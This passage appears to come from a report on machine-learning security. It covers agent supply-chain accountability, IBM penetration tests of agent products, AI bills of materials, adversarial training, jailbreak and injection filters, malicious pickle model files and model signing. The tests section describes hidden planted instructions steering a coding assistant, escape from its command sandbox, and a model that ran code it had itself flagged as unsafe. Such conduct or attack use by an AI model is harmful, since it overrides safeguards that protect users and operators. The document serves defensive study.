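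Google and CoSAI assign responsibility for agents differently. Google lists only companies that build products on models as able to mitigate an agent's harmful actions. CoSAI assigns responsibility according to how independently the agent works. If a person starts every action, the user or the deploying organisation is primarily accountable. If the agent acts after approval or under supervision, accountability shifts to the application developer. If people step in only for exceptions, or only review the results afterwards, the developer and the supplier of the agent platform share accountability.

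CoSAI's scale works well for failures that the supplier could have prevented, such as a stop button that does not work. It works less well for excessive permissions, because a supplier may not know that a customer has connected an agent to its payroll. At the highest levels of autonomy, CoSAI therefore keeps the customer accountable for setting the agent's limits.

### Two penetration tests of agent products

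*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* examines how developers divided this work. Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues at IBM Research tested two unnamed proprietary agent products in 2025, then asked the development teams what protections they had put in place.

One of the tested systems was an assistant for programmers. When a project's owner tagged a bug report on GitHub, the assistant read the report, searched the code and proposed a repair. The testers found that someone with permission only to file reports could plant instructions that influenced the proposed repair, and could hide them from people reading the page while the assistant still processed them. The assistant could run only a restricted set of system commands, but the testers used gaps in the restrictions to take control of the environment in which it ran. From there they could reach stored copies of other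 projects' code.

The other product let customers build their own chatbots and connect them to tools. It ran customers' code without properly isolating it from the provider's systems. The testers found internal system information and data left over from earlier sessions, which created a risk that one customer could see another's data. In one test, the language model classified code as potentially unsafe but wrote and ran it anyway. Customers could also run code through a separate function that did not involve the model, so safety training for the model would not have prevented this.

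The assistant's developers told the testers that when users tag a report, "they are consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". Users could not meaningfully consent to instructions they could not see. The developers had also relied on the company's existing cloud security, which did not flag the attack because the commands came from a trusted internal service. The team behind the chatbot platform had assumed that customers would add protections before deploying their chatbots.

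Eykholt and colleagues claim that developers leave security to end users, which fits both tests, since each team had expected users to provide a safeguard. The evidence that developers also leave security to the model, through vague prompts, is weaker, because neither case study describes such a prompt as the product's main protection. Two products are also too few to show how common either habit is. The testers had the assistant's source code, which sped up their work, but they could manipulate its proposed repairs using only what an outsider can see.

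The researchers also reviewed OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, as it stood in February 2026. Its developers had added many protections, including lists of permitted users and isolated environments for running tools. But by default the main session still ran outside isolation, with the same privileges as the user's account, and the settings were so complicated that users could weaken the protections by mistake. They therefore want ready-made protections, such as an isolated environment that developers can add with a simple call. A supplier could build these once, although customers would still have to decide what data each agent needs.

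### What a buyer can ask for

A buyer can require evidence before it signs a contract. CoSAI suggests the following minimum:

| Supplier | Evidence to request |
|---|---|
| Model provider | A model card (a description of the model's purpose, training data, test results and limits), training-data documents, bias tests, red-team results and a bill of materials |
| Cloud or platform provider | An independent audit of its security controls, a summary of penetration tests and commitments on incident response |
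| Agent provider | Documents on the agent's behaviour and on how people can override it, plus an independent security audit |
| Provider of a finished AI application | Everything above that applies to its product |

Test results are useful only if they cover the product the buyer will use. A red team may have tested the model alone, without the documents and tools the buyer plans to connect to it. Results also become outdated when the model changes. CoSAI expects model providers to keep records of versions and disclose vulnerabilities. A buyer could also ask for advance notice of each change and the right to stay on the old version while it repeats its own tests. Without notice, the buyer could mistake a drop in accuracy caused by an update for drift or an attack.

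The contract also has to cover the cost of a failure. A company may have to compensate its customers before it can recover anything from a supplier. CoSAI cites a Canadian case in which an airline's chatbot contradicted the airline's policy on bereavement fares, and the airline had to pay the customer $812.02. The case involved no attack, but a company could face a similar claim if an attacker caused its chatbot to give a false answer.

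A limit on the supplier's liability can leave the buyer with most of the loss. If a contract capped liability at one year's fees of $200,000 and a breach cost $6 million, the buyer would bear at least $5.8 million, or 97%. A buyer therefore needs to know who is at fault under the contract and how much that party would pay. CoSAI recommends adding the division of responsibilities to supplier contracts. For fully autonomous agents, it also recommends demanding clauses that make the supplier accountable for the outcomes of the agents' decisions. CoSAI does not report how many buyers obtain such terms.

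### Bills of materials for models

A software bill of materials lists the components of a program, so a company can check whether it uses one with a known flaw. An AI bill of materials adds models, datasets and other parts specific to AI. The G7's *Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes a common set of entries. According to TechInformed's *CISA G7 partners outline minimum AI SBOM elements*, these entries fall into seven groups: information about the bill of materials itself, the system as a whole, models, datasets, infrastructure, security measures and performance.

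The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *US CISA G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), notes that the list supplements an ordinary bill of materials rather than replacing it. The G7 group considered a separate entry for how independently a system acts but decided against it. A buyer who wants to use CoSAI's scale for agents would therefore have to request that information separately.

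Standard bills of materials could help assign responsibility, because suppliers often know only their own part of a product. *AIGen* (2026), which presents a tool for generating these bills, cites Widder and Nafus's argument that fragmented supply chains lead to "dislocated responsibility". A company can use a bill to identify which supplier provided a component, but not to force that supplier to repair it.

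Companies that use public models often get little information about them. Erfan and colleagues used an OWASP tool to generate bills of materials for 97,940 Hugging Face models, each with more than 100 downloads.

| Information about the model | Share of bills containing it |
|---|---|
| Name and version | 100% |
| Licence | 73% |
| Link to source code | 59% |
| Datasets | 39% |
| Technical limitations | 17% |
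| Assessment of safety risks | 10% |
| Description with meaningful content | 0.2% |

The average completeness score of 54 out of 100 overstates how informative the bills are. Even the least complete bill scored 46.6, because the score includes basic entries such as the document's format and serial number. Almost every bill had a description, but only 211 of the descriptions went beyond placeholder text.

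The tool may have caused some of the gaps. Across almost 98,000 models, no bill gave the model's intended use or training information in the fields meant for them. Model cards exist partly to provide this information, so its complete absence suggests that the tool failed to extract it. Erfan and colleagues studied public pages, so their figures don't cover what suppliers give paying customers under private contracts. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) offers some evidence from inside companies. In interviews between 2022 and mid-2023, ten practitioners described the methods for tracing the parts of AI systems as ad hoc and insufficient. Ten people are too few to estimate how common this problem is, and the interviews predate the G7's list.

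A complete bill may still be wrong. *ES-Trace* (2026) notes that existing tools commonly take their information from model cards, so they repeat whatever the publisher declared. Some newer tools instead record the datasets during training and sign the result, which makes later changes easier to detect. Neither method would have exposed the gift-card annotator, because even a signed and accurate bill would list the file of one million payments without identifying its false labels.

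## Why do defences lose to other priorities?

A practitioner who knows about an attack and is responsible for preventing it still needs time and money for a defence. Most of the people Mink and colleagues interviewed were open to defending their models, but several expected deadlines, budgets or accuracy to take priority.

The engineer with 14 years of experience worked on projects so short that there was "no time nor energy to develop security defenses". The software engineer who had removed private data without being asked said learning about defences would also take time, which somebody would have to set aside. Specialists could do the work instead, but the defence contractor thought a company would need three or four of them, and that all the resources would cost "millions of dollars a year". That estimate comes from military intelligence work, where attacks are common, so an ordinary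 company might need far less.

The interviewees disagreed about whether lower accuracy is ever acceptable. The engineer with 14 years of experience thought customers would accept it if the project would otherwise collapse. The analyst in government finance gave the example of a bank, which loses money whenever its model is wrong, and concluded that the security staff, rather than the modellers, would have to adapt.

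Several ready-made tools existed by 2023, but a practitioner who has not heard of them has to start from research papers. An engineer who built transcription software said that reproducing a paper's results is "never straightforward". Some tools also require further work. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers, lets programmers install many of the models it ranks, but those models sort photographs into fixed sets of everyday categories, so a company with a different task would still have to train its own.

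### Where the cost of adversarial training comes from

Adversarial training is the best-tested defence against evasion. The developer attacks the model throughout training and teaches it to give the right answer anyway. Whereas ordinary training chooses the parameters ω that make the error on the training data small, adversarial training chooses those that keep it small after an attacker has done their worst to each input:

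min over ω of Σᵢ [ max over δ of ℓ(f(xᵢ + δ, ω), yᵢ) ]

Here xᵢ is a training input, yᵢ its correct label, ℓ a measure of the model's error, and δ the attacker's change, which must stay below a fixed size. For images, a common limit is 8 out of 255 brightness levels per pixel.

Nobody can calculate the worst change exactly, so the program approximates it for each batch of training data:

1. It adds a little random noise to the inputs.
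2. It runs them through the model and works backwards to find out how the error would respond to a change in each pixel.
3. It moves every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error, and undoes any part of the change that exceeds the limit.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has done them K times, then updates the model's parameters on the altered inputs.

Each attack step in adversarial training requires a full forward and backward pass through the model, which takes about as much computation as an ordinary parameter update. With K attack steps per update, adversarial training therefore takes roughly K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training. If a model normally trains in 40 hours on a graphics processor (GPU), seven attack steps per update raise this to about 40 × 8 = 320 hours.

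Shafahi, Xu and colleagues compared the two methods in *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019), using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. Ordinary training took 780 minutes and adversarial training with seven steps took 5,418, or 6.9 times as long. This is slightly less than the formula predicts and closer to the slowdown of about K estimated in *Fast is better than free* (2020).

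Both papers propose methods that need less computation. Shafahi and colleagues noticed that the backward pass used to update the parameters can also be used to work out how to change the pixels. Their program updates both at once and trains on each batch several times in a row, strengthening the attack with each repetition. To keep the total work constant, it goes through the whole dataset fewer times. With eight repetitions, training took 785 minutes, and the model resisted a standard attack about as well as one trained the slow way.

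Computing costs may not stop a company with a small model from using adversarial training. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, the extra 280 hours in the example cost $840, which is less than a few days of an engineer's time. A company that retrains every week would pay about $44,000 a year, and the owner of a very large model could pay far more. Adversarial training also protects only against evasion. It would not help with the false labels in the gift-card example, because it assumes that the labels are correct.

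### How much accuracy does a robust model lose?

The table shows results from RobustBench as of April 2026. "Clean" accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. "Robust" accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly when an attacker with full knowledge of the model may change every pixel by up to 8 levels out of 255. The leaderboard measures robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks, and lowers the result if someone finds a stronger attack.

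| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, CIFAR-10 | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training as published in 2018, CIFAR-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Shafahi and colleagues' cheaper version, CIFAR-10 | 86.11% | 41.47% |
| Best robust model, CIFAR-10 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Best robust model, CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 75.22% | 42.66% |

The best CIFAR-10 model appears to lose only 1.1 percentage points of clean accuracy, but it is much larger than the ordinary model in the first row and was trained on 300 million additional synthetic images. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) also links the record results of that time to larger models and tens of millions of extra images. More efficient training methods have reduced the compute needed to match the results of 2018, but the best results now take more compute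 than they did then.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the 186 robust models on RobustBench with undefended ones. The most accurate undefended model scores 99.50% on CIFAR-10, 5.8 points above the best robust model. The paper also compared robust models with undefended models of the same design, or of a similar design if nobody had published a figure for the exact one. On average, the robust models were less accurate by between 3.5 points in the easiest of four tests, which allowed only weak attacks on CIFAR-10, and 17.5 points on CIFAR-100. Without the comparisons that used a similar design, which were about half of the total, the range was 4 to 14 points. On ImageNet, a larger collection of more detailed photographs, the most robust model had a clean accuracy of 78.80% and a robust accuracy of 62.12%, although the attacker could change each pixel by only 4 levels.

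A small drop in accuracy can mean many more mistakes. In Shafahi and colleagues' experiment, seven-step adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean inputs from 95.01% to 87.25%, so the error rate rose from about 5% to nearly 13%. A company using the adversarially trained model would see about two and a half times as many errors, even if nobody attacked it.

These figures are a rough guide at best for a fraud detector or a credit model, because all of them come from image classification. The leaderboard's newest models also date from 2024. A model that resists small changes to every pixel may be weaker against other changes. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten robust models under several ways of limiting the size of a change and reports an average gap of 23.5 points for the worst of these ways.

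### Defences that failed when attackers adapted

A company that pays for a defence also needs it to keep working, but many published defences failed once researchers designed attacks specifically against them. Carlini and Wagner first bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. In 2018, they and Athalye broke a series of other defences, and adversarial training was one of the few to withstand their attacks.

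Many of these defences hid the model's weaknesses without removing them. Suppose a defence rounds the brightness of each pixel to the nearest multiple of 16 before the image reaches the model. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so an attack that measures how the model's error responds to tiny changes detects no response and can't determine how to alter the image. The developer runs this attack, sees it fail and reports that the model is robust. Researchers call this kind of false security gradient masking. A change of a few brightness levels can still move a pixel's rounded value to the next multiple of 16, so an attacker who knows about the rounding calculates the changes as if there were no rounding, then tries the resulting image on the real system. An attack that only sends queries and compares the outputs also gets around the defence, because it doesn't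 need the information that the rounding hides.

RobustBench lists several defences that performed poorly under attack. Four of them, published in 2019 and 2020, have clean accuracies of 89% to 94% but robust accuracies of 1.35%, 0.28%, 0.26% and 0%. A fifth scored 18.5% against the standard attack and 7.4% against a more persistent one. Recent models can also score lower when the attack changes. Bunzel names one model as the most robust on CIFAR-10, with 75.28%, but it ranks second on the leaderboard because an attack adapted to its design reduced its robust accuracy to 73.10%.

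A practitioner who tests a defence with a downloaded attack could easily make the original developers' mistake. Automated checks can help. The check in *Auto-ART* recognised gradient masking in 11 of 12 known cases, though with so few cases the true rate could be from 64% to nearly 100%.

Certified defences come with a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the model's answer. If the proof is correct, even an attacker who adapts to the defence has to make a larger change. But Mink and colleagues note that these defences often lower accuracy, add complexity and may require larger models. One certified model on RobustBench has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% but classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly, which would be too low for most products.

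How much this history should worry a company depends on who is likely to attack it. A defence that an expert can defeat might still stop the crude methods that most real attackers have used. The published tests measure resistance to an expert, so they give little evidence of how well a defence would stop those cruder methods. Mink and colleagues suspect that companies hesitate partly because they cannot tell how long a defence will last. A manager has an understandable reason to choose a product feature over a defence that researchers may break next year.

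### What do filters cost in language-model products?

Companies that build on a language model usually cannot retrain it, so they often place a filter in front of it to block requests that look like attacks. The filter slows down every request and also blocks some harmless ones.

The delay depends mainly on how the filter works. In *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026), an off-the-shelf filter in its default configuration raised the median response time from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds, because each request that passed the filter required three sequential calls to a language model. Fourteen seconds would hardly matter for overnight e-mail summaries, but many customers would not wait that long for a chatbot to reply.

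Large developers have reduced the overhead of their defences. According to *Exstill* (2026), the filters that Anthropic described in 2025 added 23.7% to the computation needed to run its model, and Anthropic put the overhead of a later version at about 1%. These filters target jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model break its safety rules) rather than prompt injection in general. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to decide which texts need a slower examination, and sometimes runs that examination while the model is answering. Running it in parallel saves time, but the user may have read the answer before the check is complete.

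Four other studies measured how often filters block harmless text. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's own paper, tested the company's filters on chemistry questions. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) tested Llama Guard, a filter with public parameters, on general prompts, more than half of them designed to provoke wrong refusals. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), the developers of another filter tested it on many benchmarks. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested prompt-injection detectors on harmless prompts about security.

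| Filter | Harmless text in the test | Share blocked | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's later version | One month of real queries | 0.05% | *Exstill* |
| NeMo Guardrails | Lines from computer logs | 0.1% | *Constrained-Action AI Remediation* |
| Anthropic's 2025 version | Ordinary chemistry questions | 1.50% | *Constitutional Classifiers* |
| Llama Guard | 1,805 general prompts | 1.83% | *HE-Guardrail* |
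| Anthropic's 2025 version | Very difficult chemistry questions | 26.05% | *Constitutional Classifiers* |
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | Harmless examples from many benchmarks | 26.8% | *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* |
| A detector with near-perfect scores on its usual test | Public prompts about security | About 33% | Shire and Kim |

The two rates for the same Anthropic filter differ by a factor of 17, so the questions affect the rate at least as much as the filter does. Shire and Kim chose their prompts to provoke errors and warn that the result is not an estimate for real traffic. The result is still relevant to a company whose customers often write about attacks, because a detector whose published score looks excellent could block a third of their harmless security questions.

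Shire and Kim tried every possible sensitivity setting on three detectors they had trained. None kept the overall score at 0.95 or higher while blocking no more than 10% of the harmless security prompts. Adding difficult harmless examples to the training data almost eliminated errors on similar examples but left most of the errors on prompts from public sources. The developers of HiveTraceGuard-Pro faced the same trade-off. Over six rounds of additional training data, whenever the filter caught more disguised attacks, it also tended to block more disguised harmless requests.

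If a service receives 100,000 harmless requests a day, the filter would block 50 of them at a rate of 0.05% and 1,830 at a rate of 1.83%. The company can find out which rate is closer to its own by running the filter on its past requests before it decides whether to buy.

### A calculation with invented figures

Suppose a company estimates that its model has a 5% chance each year of suffering an attack that costs $2 million. It can buy a defence that would reduce the expected loss by 60%, or monitor the model for signs of attack, which would reduce the loss by 30% because staff would stop an attack sooner. The defence costs $50,000 a year and causes 5,000 extra errors, each of which costs $20. Monitoring costs $20,000 and does not change the model's answers.

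The yearly value of a protection is the chance of an attack multiplied by the loss and by the share of the loss that the protection prevents. For the defence, this is 0.05 × $2,000,000 × 0.6 = $60,000.

| | Defence | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and staff | $50,000 | $20,000 |
| Additional errors | $100,000 | $0 |
| Expected loss prevented | $60,000 | $30,000 |
| Net result per year | −$90,000 | +$10,000 |
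| Yearly chance of attack at which it breaks even | 12.5% | 3.3% |

The last row is the total cost divided by the loss that the protection would prevent if an attack were certain. For the defence, this is $150,000 / $1,200,000 = 12.5%.

The defence is even harder to justify for a company that already monitors its model. Monitoring has reduced the loss from an attack to $1.4 million, so a defence that removes 60% of that loss saves only $840,000 per attack. At a cost of $150,000 a year, it would break even only if the yearly chance of an attack were about 18%.

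Errors account for two-thirds of the defence's cost. If the model makes 500,000 decisions a year, losing one percentage point of accuracy adds 5,000 errors. A loss of 7.76 points, as in Shafahi and colleagues' experiment, would add 38,800 errors, which would cost $776,000. The defence would then break even only if the yearly chance of an attack were 69%.

The two interviewees who disagreed about accuracy could both be right under this calculation. The analyst had in mind a bank, where each error is expensive, while the engineer was thinking of an attack that destroys the whole project. If the loss in the example were $10 million instead of $2 million, the defence would prevent an expected loss of $300,000 a year and would be worth its $150,000 cost even at a 5% chance.

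### Where do the numbers come from?

A company cannot look up the 5% figure, because no survey gives a reliable yearly rate of attacks on models. If the true chance could be anywhere from 1% to 20%, the defence would prevent an expected loss of $12,000 to $240,000, and the company would not know whether to buy it.

The break-even point is easier to use because the company only has to decide whether the chance of a successful attack is above or below it. A chance of 12.5% a year means one successful attack every eight years on average. People who know who can query the model and what an outsider would gain by fooling it may be able to judge whether that rate is plausible, even if they cannot give a figure themselves.

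The assumption that the defence prevents 60% of the loss is just as uncertain. If attackers adapted and it prevented only 10%, the yearly chance of attack would have to be 75% for the defence to break even. Monitoring is less sensitive to this assumption, but at a 5% chance of attack it still has to prevent at least 20% of the loss to cover its cost, and it can't do that if nobody reads the alerts.

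Mink and colleagues recommend that companies start with lightweight monitoring, partly because it hardly affects the model's performance and partly because its results can guide later decisions. Monitoring can provide some of the evidence on attacks that a company needs to judge a more expensive defence. It also has a drawback that the table leaves out, since stored queries may contain private information that the company then has to protect.

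Judging a defence by its average return can mislead a company that could not survive the loss from an attack. A firm with $1 million in reserves might sensibly pay for a defence that loses money on average, just as people buy insurance. Bunzel also compares defences to insurance, and suggests that losing two points of accuracy may be acceptable, while losing ten may make a model unusable.

### Who pays, and who benefits?

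In the calculation, the company bears the whole $2 million loss, but in practice its customers may bear much of it. If an attacker uses membership inference to learn that someone has a disease, the patient suffers most of the harm. Suppose customers bear $1.6 million of the loss and the company $400,000. For the company, the defence then breaks even at a yearly chance of 62.5% and monitoring at 16.7%. At a 5% chance, the company would reject both, although monitoring would leave the company and its customers together $10,000 a year better off.

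The errors can harm customers too. If a fraud detector wrongly blocks a payment, the company may lose a $20 fee while the customer misses a flight. Counting only the company's losses can therefore understate the harm caused by a defence's errors, as well as the harm caused by an attack.

Defences also burden one team and benefit another. If the chance of an attack were 20%, the defence would save the company $240,000 a year at a cost of $150,000. But the modelling team would have to report 5,000 more errors and might miss its deadline, while the savings would appear in the fraud department's accounts. A modelling manager whose bonus depends on accuracy therefore has good reason to refuse a defence that would benefit the company. The analyst who expected the security staff to adapt described this problem from the modellers' side.

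A company can reduce this conflict by charging the cost of the defence and the losses from attacks to the same budget, such as the budget of the product owner who accepts the remaining risk. It can also reserve time for vulnerability checks in advance. Mink and colleagues suggest doing this through a Security Development Lifecycle for machine learning, so that the team does not have to weigh each check against a new feature. The studies they cite in support concern ordinary software.

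## How are security checks built into the machine-learning pipeline?

A Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) for machine learning needs checks that a team can run at each stage. In 2020, Siva Kumar and colleagues reviewed the SDL for ordinary software and listed 12 areas where machine learning had no adequate equivalent: five in development, three in deployment and four in the response to an attack.

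| Stage | What was missing in 2020 | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A catalogue of attacks | Filled by MITRE ATLAS |
| Development | Secure coding rules for machine learning | Partly filled, for example by safer default settings for loading models |
| Development | Tools that analyse models for weaknesses | Partly filled, mostly for evasion |
| Development | Logs of security events in ML systems | Advice exists, but there is little evidence of use |
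| Development | Detection of attacks on running models | Still a research problem |
| Deployment | Automatic attack tests before release | Free tools exist, but there is little evidence of routine use |
| Deployment | Red teams for machine learning | In use at some large companies |
| Deployment | Centres where customers can inspect a supplier's model | Apparently still missing |
| Response | Public tracking and scoring of flaws | Partly filled for products, but not for a company's own models |
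| Response | Plans for responding to an attack | Partly filled by published analyses of incidents |
| Response | Methods for finding the cause | Research methods can trace some poisoned records |
| Response | Methods for repairing a model | Retraining works if the company can find the bad data |

### Choosing which attacks to prepare for

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, has filled the first gap most completely. Siva Kumar and colleagues had asked researchers to register new attacks with ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of methods for attacking ordinary computer systems. MITRE instead built a companion catalogue for AI called ATLAS, which it has updated since 2021. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), the September 2025 version contained 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 countermeasures and 33 case studies.

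That version also labels each technique by the strength of the evidence behind it. "Feasible", for example, means researchers have shown that the technique works in an academic setting. A company that doubts whether academic attacks matter in practice can therefore start with the techniques with stronger evidence.

According to Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, a project with 16 companies, including JPMorganChase, Siemens and Verizon Business, helped develop more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies for the ATLAS catalogue. Many of the additions concern language models and agents. MITRE now updates the catalogue every month.

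A development team can use ATLAS when writing a threat model. The team first asks what an attacker could control. For generative models, Vassilev and colleagues distinguish control of the training data, the queries, the outside material the model reads while running, and the model itself. For example, if an assistant reads customers' e-mails and issues refunds, outsiders may have no access to its training data or parameters, but they write the e-mails, so indirect prompt injection belongs at the top of the list of threats. The team then looks up the matching techniques in ATLAS and decides which ones to test.

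MITRE (2026) used ATLAS in a similar way to investigate incidents involving OpenClaw, the open-source personal assistant. Its researchers matched the attackers' behaviour to ATLAS techniques and drew the sequence of steps, which helped them identify techniques the attackers depended on. Blocking one of these would disrupt more attacks than blocking a step that attackers can easily replace.

The consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) suggests ATLAS as support for threat modelling but recommends only that companies assess it. It warns that without a shared vocabulary, teams often overlook security risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise. A team can also treat a catalogue such as ATLAS as a checklist, ticking off techniques without testing any of them. Siva Kumar and colleagues regard threat modelling, which does not itself block attacks, mainly as a way to judge how much damage an attack would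 do. They leave judging its likelihood to an independent team that tries to break in.

### Checking the training data

Many public datasets are lists of web addresses rather than copies of the images or text. An attacker can buy some of the listed domains and replace their content, and anyone who downloads the dataset afterwards will receive poisoned records. Vassilev and colleagues recommend checking downloads with cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and any change to the file produces a different string. The publisher lists a hash for each item. After downloading the dataset, the company recalculates the hashes and discards any items that do not match.

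A matching hash shows that nobody has changed the record since the publisher calculated the hash, but the record may have been false from the start. In the gift-card example, the annotator entered the false labels before delivering the file, so the file's hash would still match.

Data sanitisation tries to find bad records by their content. One method trains the model with and without a record, and excludes the record if adding it lowers accuracy. Others look for outliers, or train several models on different parts of the data and compare their predictions. These methods work better when the attacker controls a large share of the data than when they have carefully placed a few records.

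The first method would backfire in the gift-card example. The same annotator labelled the test set, so training on a false label makes the detector match the false test labels more often, which raises its measured accuracy. The company would keep the falsely labelled records and tend to discard any correctly labelled ones about the same kind of purchase.

Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof that, under certain conditions, no defence can succeed against poisoning aimed at a subgroup. They also cite research showing that defenders cannot distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature of the data unless they make some assumption about the attack. A company therefore cannot rely on software alone to find poisoned records and needs people who know the business, such as the fraud investigators who relabel a sample of payments.

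Products that look up documents before answering also need security checks after release. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* cites an experiment in which a handful of malicious documents in a large collection made the system give the attacker's chosen answer nearly 90% of the time. The company should therefore control who can add documents and record where each one came from.

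### Model files that can run code

Many model files use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and these instructions can call almost any Python function. An attacker can add an instruction that runs a command as soon as an engineer loads the model. The attack targets the surrounding software rather than the model's statistics, but it enters the company through the model file.

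The simplest protection is a format that stores only the model's parameters. Hugging Face released one, Safetensors, in September 2022. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless found that in March 2025, 44.9% of popular Hugging Face repositories, defined as those with at least 1,000 downloads a month, contained pickle files.

*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) later found pickle files in only 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. Publishers of new models may be moving away from pickle, but the lower figure does not show that companies have stopped using older files. The two studies also used different methods to identify pickle.

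#### Restricted loaders

A restricted loader allows a pickle file to call only the functions on an approved list. PyTorch now uses such a loader by default. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered models only as pickle files, and 219 (15.4%) contained a model that this loader would not load.

Some programming libraries switch off the restriction so that their models will load. Flair, a text-processing library, does this in its own loading function, so an engineer who follows the instructions for one of its models loses the protection without choosing to. That model has had more than a million downloads.

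Kellas and colleagues' loader, PickleBall, analyses a library's code to work out which functions its models need and allows only those. In their test, it stopped all 84 malicious models but refused 51 of 252 harmless ones.

#### Scanners

A scanner inspects a model file before anyone loads it. According to *PickleFuzzer* (2026), scanners are the most widely deployed protection for pickle models, and Hugging Face runs several and displays their warnings.

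A scanner can miss an attack if it opens files differently from the framework. For example, PyTorch can find and load a pickle file inside certain archives, and a scanner that does not look there will miss any malicious instructions in that file. Qin and colleagues tested three existing scanners, and none could scan the files they used for this attack.

Scanners also raise false alarms. PickleScan, one of the scanners Hugging Face uses, flagged 177 of 706 harmless files (25.1%). The rate for ordinary downloads may be lower, because these files do not seem to be a typical sample. Their number matches the 685 pickle files for which Hugging Face had no scan result plus the 21 it had marked as unsafe.

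Qin and colleagues' scanner follows a file's instructions without carrying out the dangerous ones, then judges whether each use makes sense for rebuilding a model. It caught all 92 malicious files and wrongly flagged 0.7% of harmless ones. However, the same researchers built the scanner and assembled the test files.

Suppose that one download in 1,000 is malicious and that both scanners would catch it. At the rates above, the newer scanner would raise seven false alarms for every real one, while PickleScan would raise about 250, enough that many engineers would dismiss the real one too.

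Even a perfect scanner of this kind would not find a backdoor in the model's parameters, which can be stored in Safetensors like any others. Researchers have developed ways to look for backdoors, but Vassilev and colleagues describe serious limits. One method searches for a pattern that makes the model give the same wrong answer to different inputs, but it generally assumes that the pattern is fixed. Another trains a second model to recognise models with backdoors, which requires thousands of example models. Some backdoors also survive if the buyer trains the model further on clean data.

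### Signing a model

A signature lets a company check who published a file and whether anyone has changed it since. *Sentry* (2025) and *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) describe how this works with Sigstore, a free signing system:

1. The publisher logs in with an existing account, such as one from GitHub or Google.
2. Sigstore checks the login and issues a certificate that is valid for a short time.
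3. The publisher's software signs the file and records the signature in a public log.
4. The company that downloads the file checks the signature and the log, and confirms that the signer is someone it trusts.

The company must not skip the last check, because a signature protects against someone who replaces the model on a server, but not against a publisher who signs a poisoned model or an attacker who has taken over the publisher's account.

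Publishers also have to sign every file that affects the model's behaviour. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) points out that they often sign only some files, such as the parameters, and leave out templates and configuration files. A template can determine how the operator's instructions and the user's text reach the model, so an attacker who edits it can change the product's answers while the signature on the parameters remains valid. Signing the whole package and checking the signature when the model runs prevents this attack.

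A signed provenance record describes how a file was built. Under SLSA, a framework for such records, the record identifies the system that built the file and lists the build instructions, settings and components, as *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) explains. If a company later learns that a component was compromised, it can use these records to find every model that contains it.

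Signing spread quickly in ordinary software. Developers used Sigstore to sign 46 million files and other items in the 13 months after its release in 2021. The evidence on models is older and less direct. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed commits in only 132 of 63,182 Hugging Face repositories (0.21%). A signed commit identifies who saved a change to a repository, but it does not sign the finished model. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) reported that outsiders also could not easily verify these signatures themselves, because Hugging Face did not publish its users' keys.

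*Claimed or Attested?* (2026) reports that developers had signed 17.59% of 5.9 billion software commits. Because this figure counts commits rather than repositories, it cannot be used to measure how far model publishers lag behind software developers. No newer count of signed models appears to exist.

### Testing every new version

In ordinary software development, a server automatically rebuilds and tests a program whenever a programmer submits a change. Siva Kumar and colleagues wanted companies to add attacks on models to these tests. After every change to a fraud detector's code or training data, the server would run an evasion attack against it. For a language-model product, the server would run a collection of prompt injections. Vassilev and colleagues list open-source tools for this purpose, including Garak and PyRIT for language models and AgentDojo, which tests whether data returned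 by a tool can hijack an agent.

Many testing tools soon stop being maintained. In *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026) examined 28 of them on January 21, 2026. Five had received a change to their main code in the previous 180 days, 22 had not, and the owner of the other had archived it. They estimated that half of such tools become inactive, meaning they go 180 days without a change, within about 3.4 years of their start, and that 30% are still active after five years.

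In 2020, Siva Kumar and colleagues named CleverHans and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox among the few available tools. The Toolbox is still active. CleverHans has more stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, than any other tool in the study, but its developers last changed it in 2023.

A tool that is no longer being developed may still work, but it will lack newer attacks and may stop running when the company updates its ML framework. A company that builds such a tool into its release process may end up maintaining it.

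Evasion accounts for 89.1% of the attacks the tools offer, although Siva Kumar and colleagues had called for tests of model stealing, model inversion and membership inference. Only about one tool in ten was designed for large language models.

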